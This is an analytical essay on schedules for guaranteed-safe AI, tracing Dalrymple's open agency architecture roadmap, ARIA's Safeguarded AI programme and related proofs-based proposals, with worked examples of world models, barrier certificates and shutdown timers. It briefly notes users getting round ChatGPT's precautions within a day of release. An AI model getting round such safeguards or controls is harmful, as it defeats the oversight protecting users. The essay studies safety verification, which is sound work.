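# Timescales for guaranteed-safe AI, from the open agency architecture to ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

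## What guaranteed-safe AI requires, and how its schedules can be judged

Guaranteed-safe AI is an approach to AI safety in which engineers deploy an AI system only after a checker has verified, against an explicit mathematical model of the system's environment, that the system meets a stated safety requirement. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the approach and grouped several separate research agendas under it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues wanted developers of sufficiently risky AI systems to have to show that their products are safe, under rules similar to those for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices. Proponents have given timescales for the idea since 2022, beginning with a four-stage roadmap called the open agency architecture. The idea also led to Safeguarded AI, a £59m British research programme.

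The money comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body sponsored by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Under DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), ARIA, not ministers, decides what to fund, and it may back research with a high risk of failure. Its programme directors typically serve three years, with a possible two more, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). Each director builds a programme, pays outside teams to carry it out, and may redirect or cut projects.

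David Dalrymple, who goes by "davidad", wrote the 2022 roadmap and became the first director of Safeguarded AI. He led the programme for almost three years before handing over to Nora Ammann, who had helped shape it from the start. He is now its technical adviser.

### A power grid with a guarantee

Suppose software, perhaps a neural network, is built to control a power grid by setting how much each generator and battery supplies each hour. The grid's owner will let this controller run only if the probability of a blackout in the coming year is at most one in 10,000.

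The owner first needs a world model, an explicit mathematical description of the environment in which the controller will act, including what is uncertain about it. For a grid that means the lines and their limits, the way frequency drops when demand outruns supply, the effect of cold weather on demand, and the rate at which transformers break. Dalrymple and colleagues write the world model as a function

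m : S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S))

which takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what the controller will observe and what state comes next. It returns a set because there are two sorts of ignorance to handle. Where good records exist, as they might for transformer faults, a single distribution will do (this is Bayesian uncertainty). Nobody has such records for what a saboteur might try. There the modeller lists the possible behaviours without weighting them, and the controller has to be safe under every one (Knightian uncertainty). The model can leave out a great deal, but it must cover every effect that bears on the safety requirement, and where it is inexact it should err towards allowing too much to happen.

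A safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are unacceptable and how probable they may be. For a blackout, it needs a definition that a computer can evaluate, such as "more than 100,000 customers without power for over an hour", and a limit on its probability, here one in 10,000. The wording matters because a controller that optimises hard will exploit gaps in it. This definition, for example, would allow rolling cuts of 59 minutes each.

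The specification also has to refer to the grid, not just to the controller's inputs and outputs. Dalrymple (2024) points out in *Safeguarded AI*, the first published thesis of ARIA's programme, that a rule about inputs and outputs can express some useful properties but not any physical kind of safety. His sample specification is subtler than a limit on blackouts, because it caps at one in 10,000 the probability that the AI controller harms someone who would have escaped harm if the AI had done nothing. That comparison would need changing for a grid. A grid fails if nobody balances it, so almost any blackout the controller caused would be excusable under the original comparison.

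The verifier establishes that a system meets its specification relative to the world model. Given the controller and the model, it returns a range for the quantity in the specification, say a blackout probability between 0 and 0.00008, and the owner switches the controller on only if the whole range is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0, no quantitative guarantee, to 10, a proof short enough for a person to read and check. Ad hoc testing is at level 1 and automated red-teaming at level 4. Dalrymple and colleagues count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees, and at level 8 the verifier must at least be able to quantify how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered.

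A proof certificate is evidence for a guarantee that may be hard to find but that a small, trusted program can check. One kind on Dalrymple's list, the barrier certificate, shows how this can work. Someone finds a formula that gives every state of the grid a danger score, never below zero, with three properties:

1. In every permitted starting state the score is at most 1/10,000.
2. In every blackout state the score is at least 1.
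3. From any state short of a blackout, the controller's next action leaves the expected score no higher than before, under every distribution in the world model.

A score that starts at 1/10,000 and never rises on average cannot reach 1 with a probability above 1/10,000, because otherwise its average would have risen, so the blackout probability is within the limit. Finding such a formula for a neural network may take an enormous search, which an AI system can carry out, while the checker only has to confirm the three properties. Ammann makes the same point about the grid in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme thesis, published in May 2026. A direct proof that a neural network keeps a grid stable may be out of reach, but a learned certificate can be far easier to check than to find. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a proof checker takes a few hundred lines of human-written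 code. If that code is right, nobody has to trust or understand the AI that produced the proof.

### Every starting condition, and not a sample

Dalrymple's thesis gives the requirement in a general form. In slightly simplified notation it reads

for all C ∈ I: Pr(the trajectory from C is unsafe) ≤ p

Here C is one initial condition of the environment, I is the infinite family of plausible initial conditions, and a trajectory is the course that the AI system and its surroundings take together from C. In words, the probability that things go wrong is at most p from every plausible starting point. For the grid, C might be a January evening with two power stations under repair and freezing fog on the way.

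He contrasts this with the two usual ways of vetting an AI model. In an evaluation, testers ask the model a finite set of questions and estimate how often its answers are unsafe, and the model is released if the rate is low enough. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke the worst behaviour they can, and the developer releases the model if they find none. Both methods can reveal faults, but they give little assurance about inputs that nobody tried. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before release, yet users got round its precautions within a day.

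Running more tests helps to bound the average failure rate, but it can miss rare starting conditions that violate the limit. If the grid's owner simulates 30,000 separate years and sees no blackout, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, averaged over the mixture of starting conditions in the sample. Suppose that one condition in a million leads to a certain blackout. The average rate from that cause is then one in a million, well within the limit, and 30,000 runs have only about a 3 per cent chance of including the bad case. The "for all C" requirement still fails, and an attacker who learns which evening is the bad one can wait for it.

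Evidence from samples can also become outdated. A million miles of safe driving justifies some confidence in a driverless car, but only on the roads where it drove. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them.

### What the proof leaves open

A guarantee of this kind holds only relative to the world model. If the modeller did not know that two safety relays share a software fault, the certificate remains mathematically valid even when that fault makes both relays fail.

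Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to quantify this. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A controller that provably satisfies its specification in the model should satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a grid controller that acts hourly, n is 8,760 in a year. Even if ε is one in a million, the chance that the model fails at some point in the year can be as high as 0.9 per cent, nearly ninety times the owner's limit on blackouts. A modelling error may not cause a blackout, but it voids the proof's guarantee. Reducing the yearly chance of an error to one in 10,000 would require a model that is wrong less than about once in 88 million hours.

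The proposed remedy is to have monitors check the model against incoming readings while the system runs. If the readings fall outside what the model allows, a simpler backup takes over, because operators can't simply switch off a grid's controller. The owner can also verify the controller for one day at a time and renew its permission to run each morning. This makes each proof easier, but the daily risks still add up over a year.

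Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough. First, a model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model yields a weak guarantee rather than a false one. Second, every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least writes them down. Third, an AI that could reliably carry out elaborate, dangerous plans would itself be proof that accurate models can exist. This last reply seems to me to move too easily from accurate models to auditable ones. The approach depends on auditing, and humans may be unable to audit a model that works inside a powerful AI. Dalrymple and colleagues concede a version of this problem for human behaviour, where they expect that accuracy and interpretability may diverge.

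### Four kinds of time claim

So "how long until guaranteed-safe AI?" is a poor question until someone specifies the system. Engineers already write adequate models by hand for some aircraft controllers, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that hand-written models will suffice for AI systems that interact directly with the world economy. A date for the first kind of system is therefore little guide to when the second will arrive. Dates can also express different kinds of claim, and the grid's owner could make four of them.

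A target date is the date by which a proponent hopes to reach a stage, as in "We hope to have a certified controller running by 2030." It is easy to test if the proponent described the stage clearly enough beforehand. In this example, the test is whether the controller is running with its certificate by then.

A latest date is the date by which a plan needs a stage to be reached, and it is set by something outside the project. For example, if an old control system goes out of service at the end of 2032, the new one must be ready by then. In AI safety, the outside event is usually the arrival of AI systems too capable to run without a guarantee, and nobody knows when that will be. A latest date therefore has to be checked against both the project's progress and the timing of the outside event, because a team can meet every target and still be too late if the event comes early.

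Suppose neighbouring grid companies promise not to use uncertified controllers while certified ones are being developed, but will keep that promise for at most eight years. Those eight years are a maximum tolerable duration. They have no calendar dates until the promise begins, and they are not a forecast of how fast the work will go. The figure of under fifteen years in Dalrymple's thesis is also a maximum tolerable duration. Testing it requires asking separately whether the parties would wait that long and whether the work would be finished in that time.

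The last claim gives the dates of a funding phase, with bids closing in March and the contract starting in June. The funder's records show whether those dates were met, but little else. An agency can make every award on schedule and get nothing that works, or make one six months late for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the research.

When a promised result is missing, the reason matters as much as the date it was due. A stage is late if people are still working towards it after its date has passed. Some lateness and failure at ARIA should be unsurprising, because the UK government expected from the outset that most of the agency's programmes might fall short of their aims.

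In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a competition for machine-learning work shortly before applications closed. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he now expected ordinary progress in AI to supply many of the capabilities the winning team would have built. Because no team won the award, the cancellation is not evidence about whether one could have delivered on time, but it does show that Dalrymple's expectations about the pace of AI had changed.

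An aim is replaced when the people responsible for it adopt a different one. The programme had hoped for a timely international consensus on checking AI systems before deployment, but in her thesis Ammann judged this less likely than before and turned the programme towards making society more resilient. The programme runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, so anything promised for its end is not yet due in December 2026.

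These distinctions can make a schedule look more realistic than it was. A director with authority to change the plan can withdraw a promise before it is due, so it never counts as missed. Having few missed dates is therefore weak evidence that the dates were realistic. A better test is to compare each promise, as originally worded, with the progress made by the day the plan changed.

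## The open agency architecture roadmap of 2022–2023

The earliest schedule in this history is a four-stage roadmap from April 2023. It belongs to a plan that Dalrymple, writing as davidad, had posted online on 20 December 2022. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, he asked how to build an AI system that ends the "acute risk period" without creating catastrophic risks of its own. The acute risk period is the years in which somebody could release a catastrophic AI and nobody could reliably prevent it. Such a system would have to do far more than run a power grid, and Dalrymple allowed for one that builds infrastructure across the planet.

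Dalrymple called the post an early draft and gave no schedule in it. The dates come from *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), an explanation by Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie based on their conversations with him. He proofread it and wrote much of the annex that contains the roadmap, so the dates can fairly be attributed to him.

### From a world model to a temporary policy

Work on the architecture starts with the world model. AI services called modellers turn scientific data into pieces of a formal model, and people review each piece much as programmers review one another's code. Kolly and Segerie thought the modellers would have to be language models not far short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people across most tasks. The world model describes things at several scales, using the finer ones only where they matter. For example, it has to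 cover the chemistry of explosions when a robot is doing a chemistry experiment, but not when a robot is sweeping the same room. Version-control software, similar to what programmers use, records who approved each change and where experts agreed to disagree.

People then have to state what they want in the model's formal language, with help from further AI services called elicitors. Some elicitors look for gaps in the requirements by generating courses of events that satisfy all of them but that people would hate. Most requirements forbid some harm, and a few describe the job to be done.

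Planning takes place inside the world model. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, searches for a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Dalrymple cites as a precedent MuZero, a program that plays Go by planning with a model of the game. During training, a verified simulator exposes the policy to the worst events the world model allows. Since the stakeholders weight their requirements differently, training produces several candidate policies. A bargaining solver picks one for which no alternative would make one stakeholder better off without making another worse off.

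Before anyone uses the policy, the plan's verifier, a model checker, puts bounds on how well the policy meets the requirements. Other AI systems may suggest where it should look first. Bad suggestions slow the check but cannot make its result wrong. The stakeholders then read reports on the policy and on what would probably happen without it, and decide whether to go ahead.

The approved policy runs for a limited time. It makes high-level decisions and hands detailed tasks, such as writing a program or moving a robot arm, to small policies that run for even less time. Developers set the reward to turn negative after the time limit unless the policy has moved to a shutdown state, so a policy trained on that reward should tend to stop. This works as a shutdown timer but does not give people a button to stop the policy early.

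### Four hypotheses

Dalrymple thought the plan would work if four hypotheses were true. The first, the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, was that developers can train a world model accurate enough to end the acute risk period, and that a group of people can fully understand this model the way scientists understand existing science. He wanted the model to be "infra-Bayesian", which here means evaluating each policy under the worst probability distribution in the model's set, as in the grid example.

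A commenter on the post pointed out that much of the difficulty lay in choosing this set. It has to be broad enough that any harmful plan looks harmful in at least one of the models, but narrow enough that some useful plan passes in all of them. The commenter argued that if this balance is possible, a much smaller example should already show it. According to the commenter, Dalrymple agreed and had such a demonstration on his list.

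The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis, which concerns the requirements, holds that people can find an understandable set of features of the future, each scored so that zero is good, and that keeping them all near zero would make human survival highly probable. Those features need not cover everything people value. In an example from Dalrymple, reported by Kolly and Segerie, you can protect your hearing without understanding music by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. Dalrymple's main candidate for such features was respect for boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and the outside world. An AI limited in this way could protect people from violence and pandemics, but it probably could not cure their cancer, because cancer takes place inside the boundary.

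In a reply to a reader of the explanation, Gabin Kolly admitted to remaining a bit sceptical until someone produced a mathematical model of human boundaries or a very convincing prototype.

Dalrymple's third hypothesis, on the feasibility of model checking, includes a time condition. He supposed that developers could learn to train policies on which a formally verified checker can put high-confidence bounds, and that they could do it "soon enough that switching to this strategy would be a strong Pareto improvement" for a coalition able to carry out the plan. Joining has to leave the coalition's members better off than carrying on as they were, so the deadline depends on what companies and governments believe about their alternatives. For example, if the leading AI companies expect to profit from unchecked systems in 2030, a checker that works in 2035 is too late, but one that works in 2028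 might win them over.

There was some reason for optimism about checking. According to Kolly and Segerie, the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and about a million in 2022. But network size is only part of the problem. For policies trained by reinforcement learning, model checking worked only in simple environments, and Kolly and Segerie did not know whether it could scale up within a few years.

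The Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis, the last of the four, is that developers can limit a policy's time horizon so that even a very capable one does not lock the world into a particular future. Dalrymple was "pretty confident" of it, but less definite about how long the limit should be. In the 2022 post he suggested some number of decades for the top-level policy, whereas Kolly and Segerie give the example of a week, with a minute for the small policies under it. They report that he was optimistic about finding requirements that would keep people safe for a few weeks, and they warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. The requirements can be much less demanding if the limit is a few weeks, but stakeholders then have to approve a new policy every few weeks until someone solves the harder problem of giving AI good values.

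Dalrymple expected that if any hypothesis was false, people would find out before deployment, and the result would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That is attractive, but if a coalition gave up faster methods for five years and then learned that the checker would not scale, it would have five fewer years to prevent the outcome it feared.

In a comment on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, Dalrymple described the architecture as closer to a research agenda than to something engineers knew how to build, and thought it "only about 30% likely to work in time". The comment is undated in his list of comments, but it appears next to replies about a post from August 2023, so it was probably written in the second half of that year. The estimate covers both the technical work and the deadline, and he did not tie it to the dates in the roadmap. If success required only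 the four hypotheses, and they were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 74 per cent to give 30 per cent overall. He could therefore find every part of the plan quite plausible, as he said he did, and still expect the plan as a whole to fail.

### Cheaper than the Large Hadron Collider?

The world model was the largest piece of work. Dalrymple agreed that it would be among humanity's most significant science projects, but Kolly and Segerie report that he expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

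He supported this by arguing that the model need not contain all of science. A policy that passes the checker would be too cautious to interfere with exotic physics experiments, so the model could start at quantum chemistry and leave out everything more fundamental. AI would also do much of the work. Kolly and Segerie describe the job as going through two million scientific papers, of which only a handful contain crucial information. They point out that people have already built Microsoft Flight Simulator and The Sims, and argue that a language model able to program such games quickly would not be far from being able to write the world model.

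The comparison with games is weaker than it looks, because players tolerate a flight simulator's errors and nobody trains a powerful optimiser to exploit them. Kolly and Segerie themselves list serious obstacles. Simulating a room molecule by molecule would take too much computing power, and it was unclear how much of the biosphere and human society the model would have to include. As far as they knew, nobody had ever run an infra-Bayesian simulation of any size. The model would also need reviewers, and Kolly and Segerie cite a claim by Vanessa Kosoy, a developer of infra-Bayesianism, that only three people in the world fully understood the main series of articles on it.

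Even if Dalrymple was right about the cost, he had not said how long the work would take. More money may not shorten a project whose next step is to develop a new mathematical theory. Kolly and Segerie thought two gaps had to be closed before anyone went much further. There was no computational work on infra-Bayesianism, and there was no "meta-ontology", their term for a common mathematical language for models of different kinds. The second gap matters for a power grid, for example, because its frequency drifts continuously, its circuit breakers switch at particular instants, and its weather forecasts arrive at intervals. Engineers have good mathematics for each of these, but the world model has to combine them and attach uncertainty to the result.

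### A roadmap for the fastest case

Kolly and Segerie introduce the roadmap as ambitious, with things happening "as fast as possible". Its early dates are therefore best-case targets, and missing them by a few months would show little.

Stage 1, a set of research projects, was dated to the third quarter of 2023, which began ten weeks after publication. Interns would try to work out the theory of the meta-ontology and study the heuristics that guide a model checker's search. They would also try to build a toy "infra-Bayesian Super Mario" and then apply the same framework to smart electricity grids, and to train language models to write models in PRISM, an existing language for describing systems that involve chance.

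The roadmap also called for successfully training a language model to guide a model checker, and the annex explains how. Researchers would take an existing checker, record the choices that its hand-written search rules make on many problems, and train a language model to imitate those choices. They would then replace the rules with the language model and continue training it, rewarding it for solving problems quickly. Any competent team could have tried this in 2023, and the result would have been direct evidence for or against the third hypothesis.

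In stage 2, dated to the fourth quarter of 2023, AI companies would start their own projects. Dalrymple would need to offer them well-defined projects that required a lot of computing power, and show them early results, including some from the work on the meta-ontology. The schedule thus allowed about one quarter between starting work on a basic mathematical question and using the results to recruit companies.

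In Stage 3, "the critical thing", the AI labs would make a formal arrangement to increase their investment in the architecture together. This would happen in late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028. According to the annex, it would require credibility with the labs, introductions to their chief executives, a clear request, a worked-out bargaining mechanism, and a public position paper signed by famous people. The hard part would be finding people with a strong reputation inside the labs who were already working on the plan.

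Stage 4 was an international consortium to build the architecture, with planning to begin in 2024. The latest date for the consortium to "credibly" exist was 2029, so that people who want AI to advance quickly would not experience the plan as a slowdown. If the labs waited until 2028, the latest date for stage 3, to commit themselves, governments and companies would have only about a year to create an international body.

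The roadmap ends in 2029, when an organisation was supposed to be in place to build the architecture. It gives dates for the agreement to build it, but none for finishing the world model, verifying the first policy or switching it on, so 2029 is not a date for guaranteed-safe AI.

In their criticisms of the plan, Kolly and Segerie wrote that the major labs would have to stop developing ever larger models for at least a year during construction, and for longer if the simulation needed a great deal of computing. The timing would also be tight, because AI had to be almost general before it could write the world model, yet the work had to be complete before anyone built something dangerous. Kolly and Segerie suspected that any AI able to write the model could also publish papers at a leading machine-learning conference, which they regarded as the point where AI could start to improve itself.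 If they were right, the work could start only after the danger had begun, and the labs would have to hold back together until it was finished.

### A prototype plan without dates

Three weeks after the earlier roadmap, Turan, Collins and colleagues, including Dalrymple and Segerie, proposed a smaller plan in *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency Architecture* (2023). The work would begin with tools for making collective decisions, such as how a town should divide a budget, and would be led by the AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit. A simplified version that people could use soon was meant to bring in collaborators and show the labs that the approach was feasible.

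The plan divides into nine sub-projects:

1. Train a language model to turn a plain description of a decision into a formal list of the options.
2. If that is too hard, have it fill in templates for common types of decision.
3. Build a conversational tool that obtains probabilities from experts.
4. Build an interface in which experts can express uncertainty about a model's quantities.
5. Apply verified reinforcement learning to decisions that recur, such as quarterly planning.
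6. Train language models to write formal models of the world.
7. Develop the mathematics for models that run in continuous time.
8. Collect the public's preferences between options.
9. Combine those preferences into one decision by Nash bargaining.

Some of these sub-projects were modest. For a town budget, the option space in the first is the set of functions f that give each proposal i an amount f(i) ≥ 0, with a total of at most the budget b. The seventh was pure research, and Turan and colleagues noted that the first version did not need it.

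The ninth had the most to show. In Nash bargaining, each party i has a utility uᵢ(x) for every outcome x and a utility dᵢ for what happens if talks fail, and the solver picks the outcome that maximises the product

(u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂) × …

among outcomes that leave nobody worse off than failure would. Dalrymple defined failure as letting a randomly chosen party dictate the result. Suppose two residents would each score their own favourite plan at 10, the other's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 7. A random dictator gives each of them 5 on average. The compromise gains each of them 2, for a product of 4, while either favourite leaves one of them 5 points below the fallback. The solver picks the compromise. Dalrymple had already written code for the case of two parties.

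He and three colleagues had also spent a few days on a harder problem. PRISM-style models have a finite number of states, so modellers have to divide continuous quantities like temperature or cost into cells. With ten cells per quantity, three quantities give a thousand combinations and twelve give a trillion. The team tried using a learning algorithm to choose better cells and got promising preliminary results in low dimensions, where the problem is mildest.

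Turan and colleagues attached no dates to any of the nine, so nobody can say the project ran late. They also left most of the work on simulation, model checking and time-limited policies outside the plan. A finished prototype would have tested whether people can state options and preferences formally, but it would have revealed much less about whether anyone can verify a powerful AI.

### What had happened by early 2025

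Segerie later reviewed the roadmap on LessWrong, the forum where the explanation had appeared. The review mentions OpenAI's o3 model, so it was written no earlier than the last days of 2024. By then Dalrymple was running ARIA's programme, and Segerie thought the non-technical parts of the plan were on track but the technical parts were not.

| Stage | Roadmap date | What would count as reaching it | Segerie's review | Position in December 2026 |
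|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Research projects | Third quarter of 2023 | Results from the intern projects and a language model that guides a checker | Not really accomplished | Missed as scheduled; ARIA took over the theory |
| 2. Industry projects | Fourth quarter of 2023 | Projects under way inside AI labs | No longer meaningful because of ARIA | Replaced by public funding |
| 3. Lab commitments | Late 2024 or 2025; 2028 at the latest | A joint, formal arrangement by labs to invest more | Almost reached | No such arrangement by the target date; latest date still ahead |
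| 4. International consortium | By 2029, with planning from 2024 | A consortium to build the architecture | International coordination an even bigger bottleneck than he had thought | Not yet due |

For stage 1, Segerie's answer was "Nope" on the checker's heuristics, Super Mario and the smart grids. Language models could already more or less write PRISM models, and he expected general progress in AI to finish the job without a special project. The meta-ontology was perhaps the most important item. The roadmap had assigned it to interns for one quarter, but more than a year after that quarter ended, it was still in progress at ARIA, which had hired what he calls a massive team of mathematicians for it. A best-case schedule can excuse some delay, but the roadmap underestimated the size of this task as well as the time it would take.

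The lack of prototypes worried Segerie most and was his main reason for not recommending more "safe by design" research to policymakers. He reasoned that if an infra-Bayesian Super Mario was simple to make, someone should have made it after two years, and if it was not simple, people ought to know that. He believed that the AI Objectives Institute had tried something, but he knew of nothing public.

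It is unclear what the Mario project was. Another commenter, who had studied infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy for half a year, had no idea what the phrase could mean and said Kosoy could not guess either. Someone replied that it might mean using a video game as the setting for the gatekeeper, ARIA's planned workflow for checking an AI before it acts. The same person later added that ARIA had a new funding call for exactly that.

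A small version is easy to imagine, though. Suppose the character falls at each jump with an unspecified probability between 1 and 5 per cent, and the total risk of a fall must stay below 10 per cent. A route with two jumps has a worst-case risk of 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 per cent and passes. A route with three jumps and more coins has a worst case of about 14.3 per cent and fails, although its risk would be only 3 per cent if every jump were as safe as the range allows. If the range is widened to run from 0 to 10 per cent, the worst case for two jumps rises to 19 per cent and neither route passes. The commenter of 2022 had asked about this balance. Two routes can be checked by hand, but a prototype with a trained policy and a real checker could have shown how quickly the balance becomes hard to find as the game grows.

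Segerie's judgement that stage 3 was "almost here" is harder to accept. He based it on the millions Dalrymple had obtained from ARIA and on the position paper, which Dalrymple had published with famous co-authors including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had become the programme's scientific director. But the roadmap defined the stage as a collective commitment by the labs, and Segerie names no lab that had committed. ARIA's money came from the British public. The roadmap listed the position paper among the things needed to obtain the commitment, so publishing it completed part of the preparation.

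Skipping stage 2 may even have made stage 3 harder. Projects inside the labs were the obvious way to find respected insiders who already worked on the plan, and the annex had described finding such people as the hard part. Although ARIA could pay mathematicians without the labs' help, it could not give the labs a reason to change their own research.

Segerie still saw this as the only plan that might produce a very powerful AI able to end the acute risk period in a fairly democratic way, and he praised Dalrymple's success in building coalitions. But he concluded that it would probably not happen in time. He suggested that the plan might "decay gracefully" into a less demanding version, in which developers build AI with ordinary software engineering and give up formal verification. In a separate 2025 discussion of theoretical safety research in general, Segerie estimated that short timelines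 to powerful AI make long-horizon work about ten times less useful.

### The robot factory

A second reviewer in the thread had discussed the plan with Dalrymple in person and was unconvinced from the start. The reviewer wrote that Dalrymple often had more specific tricks than the explanation contained, but that they did not change the overall picture much. The reviewer found it very implausible that building a good enough simulation would be as easy as building the Large Hadron Collider, and also doubted that anyone could prove the relevant properties or persuade the labs to bear the cost.

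The reviewer's test case was a superhumanly efficient factory, designed by AI, that makes robots. The reviewer did not believe that anyone could build and run it under a proof of safety, and regarded a factory like this as roughly the minimum for AI to be useful. The same question applies to household robots and to software that AI writes for people to run on their own computers. If such uses are out of scope, the reviewer wanted to know why that would be acceptable.

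Dalrymple answered part of this in a comment elsewhere. He agreed that a system built to these standards would most likely fail by doing nothing, but he thought some valuable tasks could avoid that. His example was robots that install solar panels without harming animals or irreversibly altering existing structures, and that talk to people only from a highly structured script. He accepted that such tasks might not be enough to end the acute risk period. The example is a fair reply to the charge that nothing useful could pass, but a safe solar installer falls well short of the 2022 plan, which was supposed to end that period.

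The reviewer also took the architecture to be permanent, since it offered no safe way to automate further safety research. But Dalrymple had described it, in answers to questions under the 2022 post, as a compromise motivated by short timelines, to be followed in the long run by AI that people could trust more fully. Making the architecture temporary lowers the standard for the requirements but not for the proof, so it does not answer the factory objection, which was about the proof.

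The sceptic and the admirer agreed on method. The reviewer believed that most of the technical work so far had gone into mathematical foundations, and would have started instead with small prototypes to test the parts of the plan most likely to fail. The reviewer expected the prototypes to fail, which was a reason to build them early. If Dalrymple expected them to succeed, that was also a reason, because a working prototype would have surprised many people and won support for the plan. The roadmap had scheduled such experiments first, in 2023, but the programme that replaced it began by funding theory.

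### The dates that remain

In March 2024 Dalrymple added a note to his 2022 post. He wrote that his ARIA thesis had made the draft largely outdated and that he no longer used "open agency architecture" as a proper name, although he still considered the new programme to be an example of one. By then the date for stage 1 had passed by about six months and the date for stage 2 by about three. Segerie's later review shows that neither stage had been reached, so the roadmap had missed its first two deadlines before Dalrymple added the note.

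The dates for the labs' commitment (2028 at the latest) and the consortium (2029) are still in the future, but no current plan depends on them, and the programme's leaders have since lost much of their confidence in an international consensus. The labs could still reach such an agreement within two years, but it would have to come from negotiations that the 2023 roadmap did not start, and construction would begin only after that.

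## What other proponents and critics said about how long it would take

Dalrymple's roadmap was unusual in giving years. Three other well-known proposals share its basic idea, but none gives a date for a working system. They mostly give conditions instead, such as AI becoming good enough to find the proofs.

### "Soon", if AI can find the proofs

In *Provably safe systems*, the earliest of the three (September 2023), Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that powerful AI should run only as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it obeys its specification. Hardware would enforce the rule. A graphics chip would not run a program without a valid proof, and a DNA synthesiser would not operate without a proof of safety. They expected all this to be technically feasible "soon" but did not say how soon.

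Tegmark and Omohundro's optimism depended on AI writing the code and proving that it met its specification. Humans had done both for an operating-system kernel called seL4, but only with "gargantuan effort". The other two steps were discovering an algorithm and specifying what the code must do. Machine learning already outdid people at discovering algorithms for tasks like translation, and Tegmark and Omohundro wanted people to stay in charge of the specification.

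Proponents had some evidence that AI could find proofs. An OpenAI system proved 56.5 per cent of the theorems in the Metamath library in 2020, and a Meta system proved 82.6 per cent in 2022. Proponents also had reason to expect better results, because language models could shorten the search. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, so a 40-symbol proof with two options for each symbol has about a trillion candidates. If a language model can guess a useful halfway point, the search splits into two halves with about a million candidates each. Good programmers usually have an informal argument for why their code works, which supplies such halfway points.

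Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that one of their routes may come too late. A neural network would write out what it has learned as code, which could then be checked. But humans are the only species that does this fairly well, so the skill may require the very AGI that the method is meant to make safe. In their other route, a second AI would take the first network apart and extract its algorithms. This is mechanistic interpretability, a field so small in 2023 that they included a photograph of its largest conference to show how few people attended.

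Tegmark and Omohundro's paper forecasts when AGI will arrive, not how long it would take to make it safe. It cites median estimates on Metaculus, a forecasting site, that put AGI in 2027 or 2032 depending on the definition, with superintelligence a few years later. These dates serve as deadlines for their plan. To the objection that automating verification would take decades, they reply that most AI researchers had recently thought the same about GPT-4's abilities. That is a good reason to doubt that it would take decades, but it does not support any particular shorter estimate.

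A follow-up, *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), reported that many researchers in the area thought AI would prove theorems at PhD level in about two years. That estimate turned out to be about right. In a talk of the same name, Tegmark (2025) reported that the success rate of automatic verification had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year.

Goldhaber and Omohundro concluded from the forecast that preparation, such as libraries of specifications, should take priority over building large systems with existing tools. They reasoned that a team that would have needed a year at the time to build and test a controller for an industrial process might, two years later, get a verified one from an AI in an afternoon. This is sensible if the forecast is right, but for those two years an outsider can't easily tell whether a project is waiting for better AI or has stalled.

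Goldhaber and Omohundro also sketched a hopeful scenario for 2025, in which people adapt Meta's Llama 4 model to rewrite existing software with proofs, and the world's software vulnerabilities rapidly disappear. They offered this only as a possibility, and the vulnerabilities remain. They gave no timescale for replacing insecure hardware, saying only that it would be a much larger project.

### Grades in place of dates

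Dalrymple and colleagues set no dates in their joint paper of May 2024. They came closest when they sketched an AI prover trained on the literature of mathematics and computer science, a full version of which they thought "may be realizable in the coming years". In the sketch, one model translates informal statements into a formal language, another tries to prove them, and the successes become training data for both.

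What the paper has instead of a schedule is a set of grades. The verifier's scale from 0 to 10 has counterparts for the other two components:

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None |
| 1 | A black-box simulator learned from data | Human judges assess the system |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people can test against their own models | Rules in plain language that a black-box AI interprets |
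| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for a few limited properties |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physics | Logical rules that use neural networks to recognise some human concepts |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world | Rules put together by AI from parts that people have audited |
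| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety |
| 7 | – | Everything that people might want, in every context |

A project can therefore make progress on one component without advancing the others. It can also mix levels within a system, for example by modelling its sensors rigorously and the people around it more loosely. Dalrymple and colleagues list products that may be feasible even if their most ambitious proposals are not, including computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in permitted places, and remote kill switches. The login system needs only a limited specification, and most of its world model is a model of the computer itself.

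They wanted an "anytime" portfolio of research because nobody knew when AI would reach each level of danger. Methods that took little effort, like testing, would be ready early and stronger ones would follow, so some method would always be available. They also expected verification to take less effort after the first systems, since later ones could reuse the same specifications and methods.

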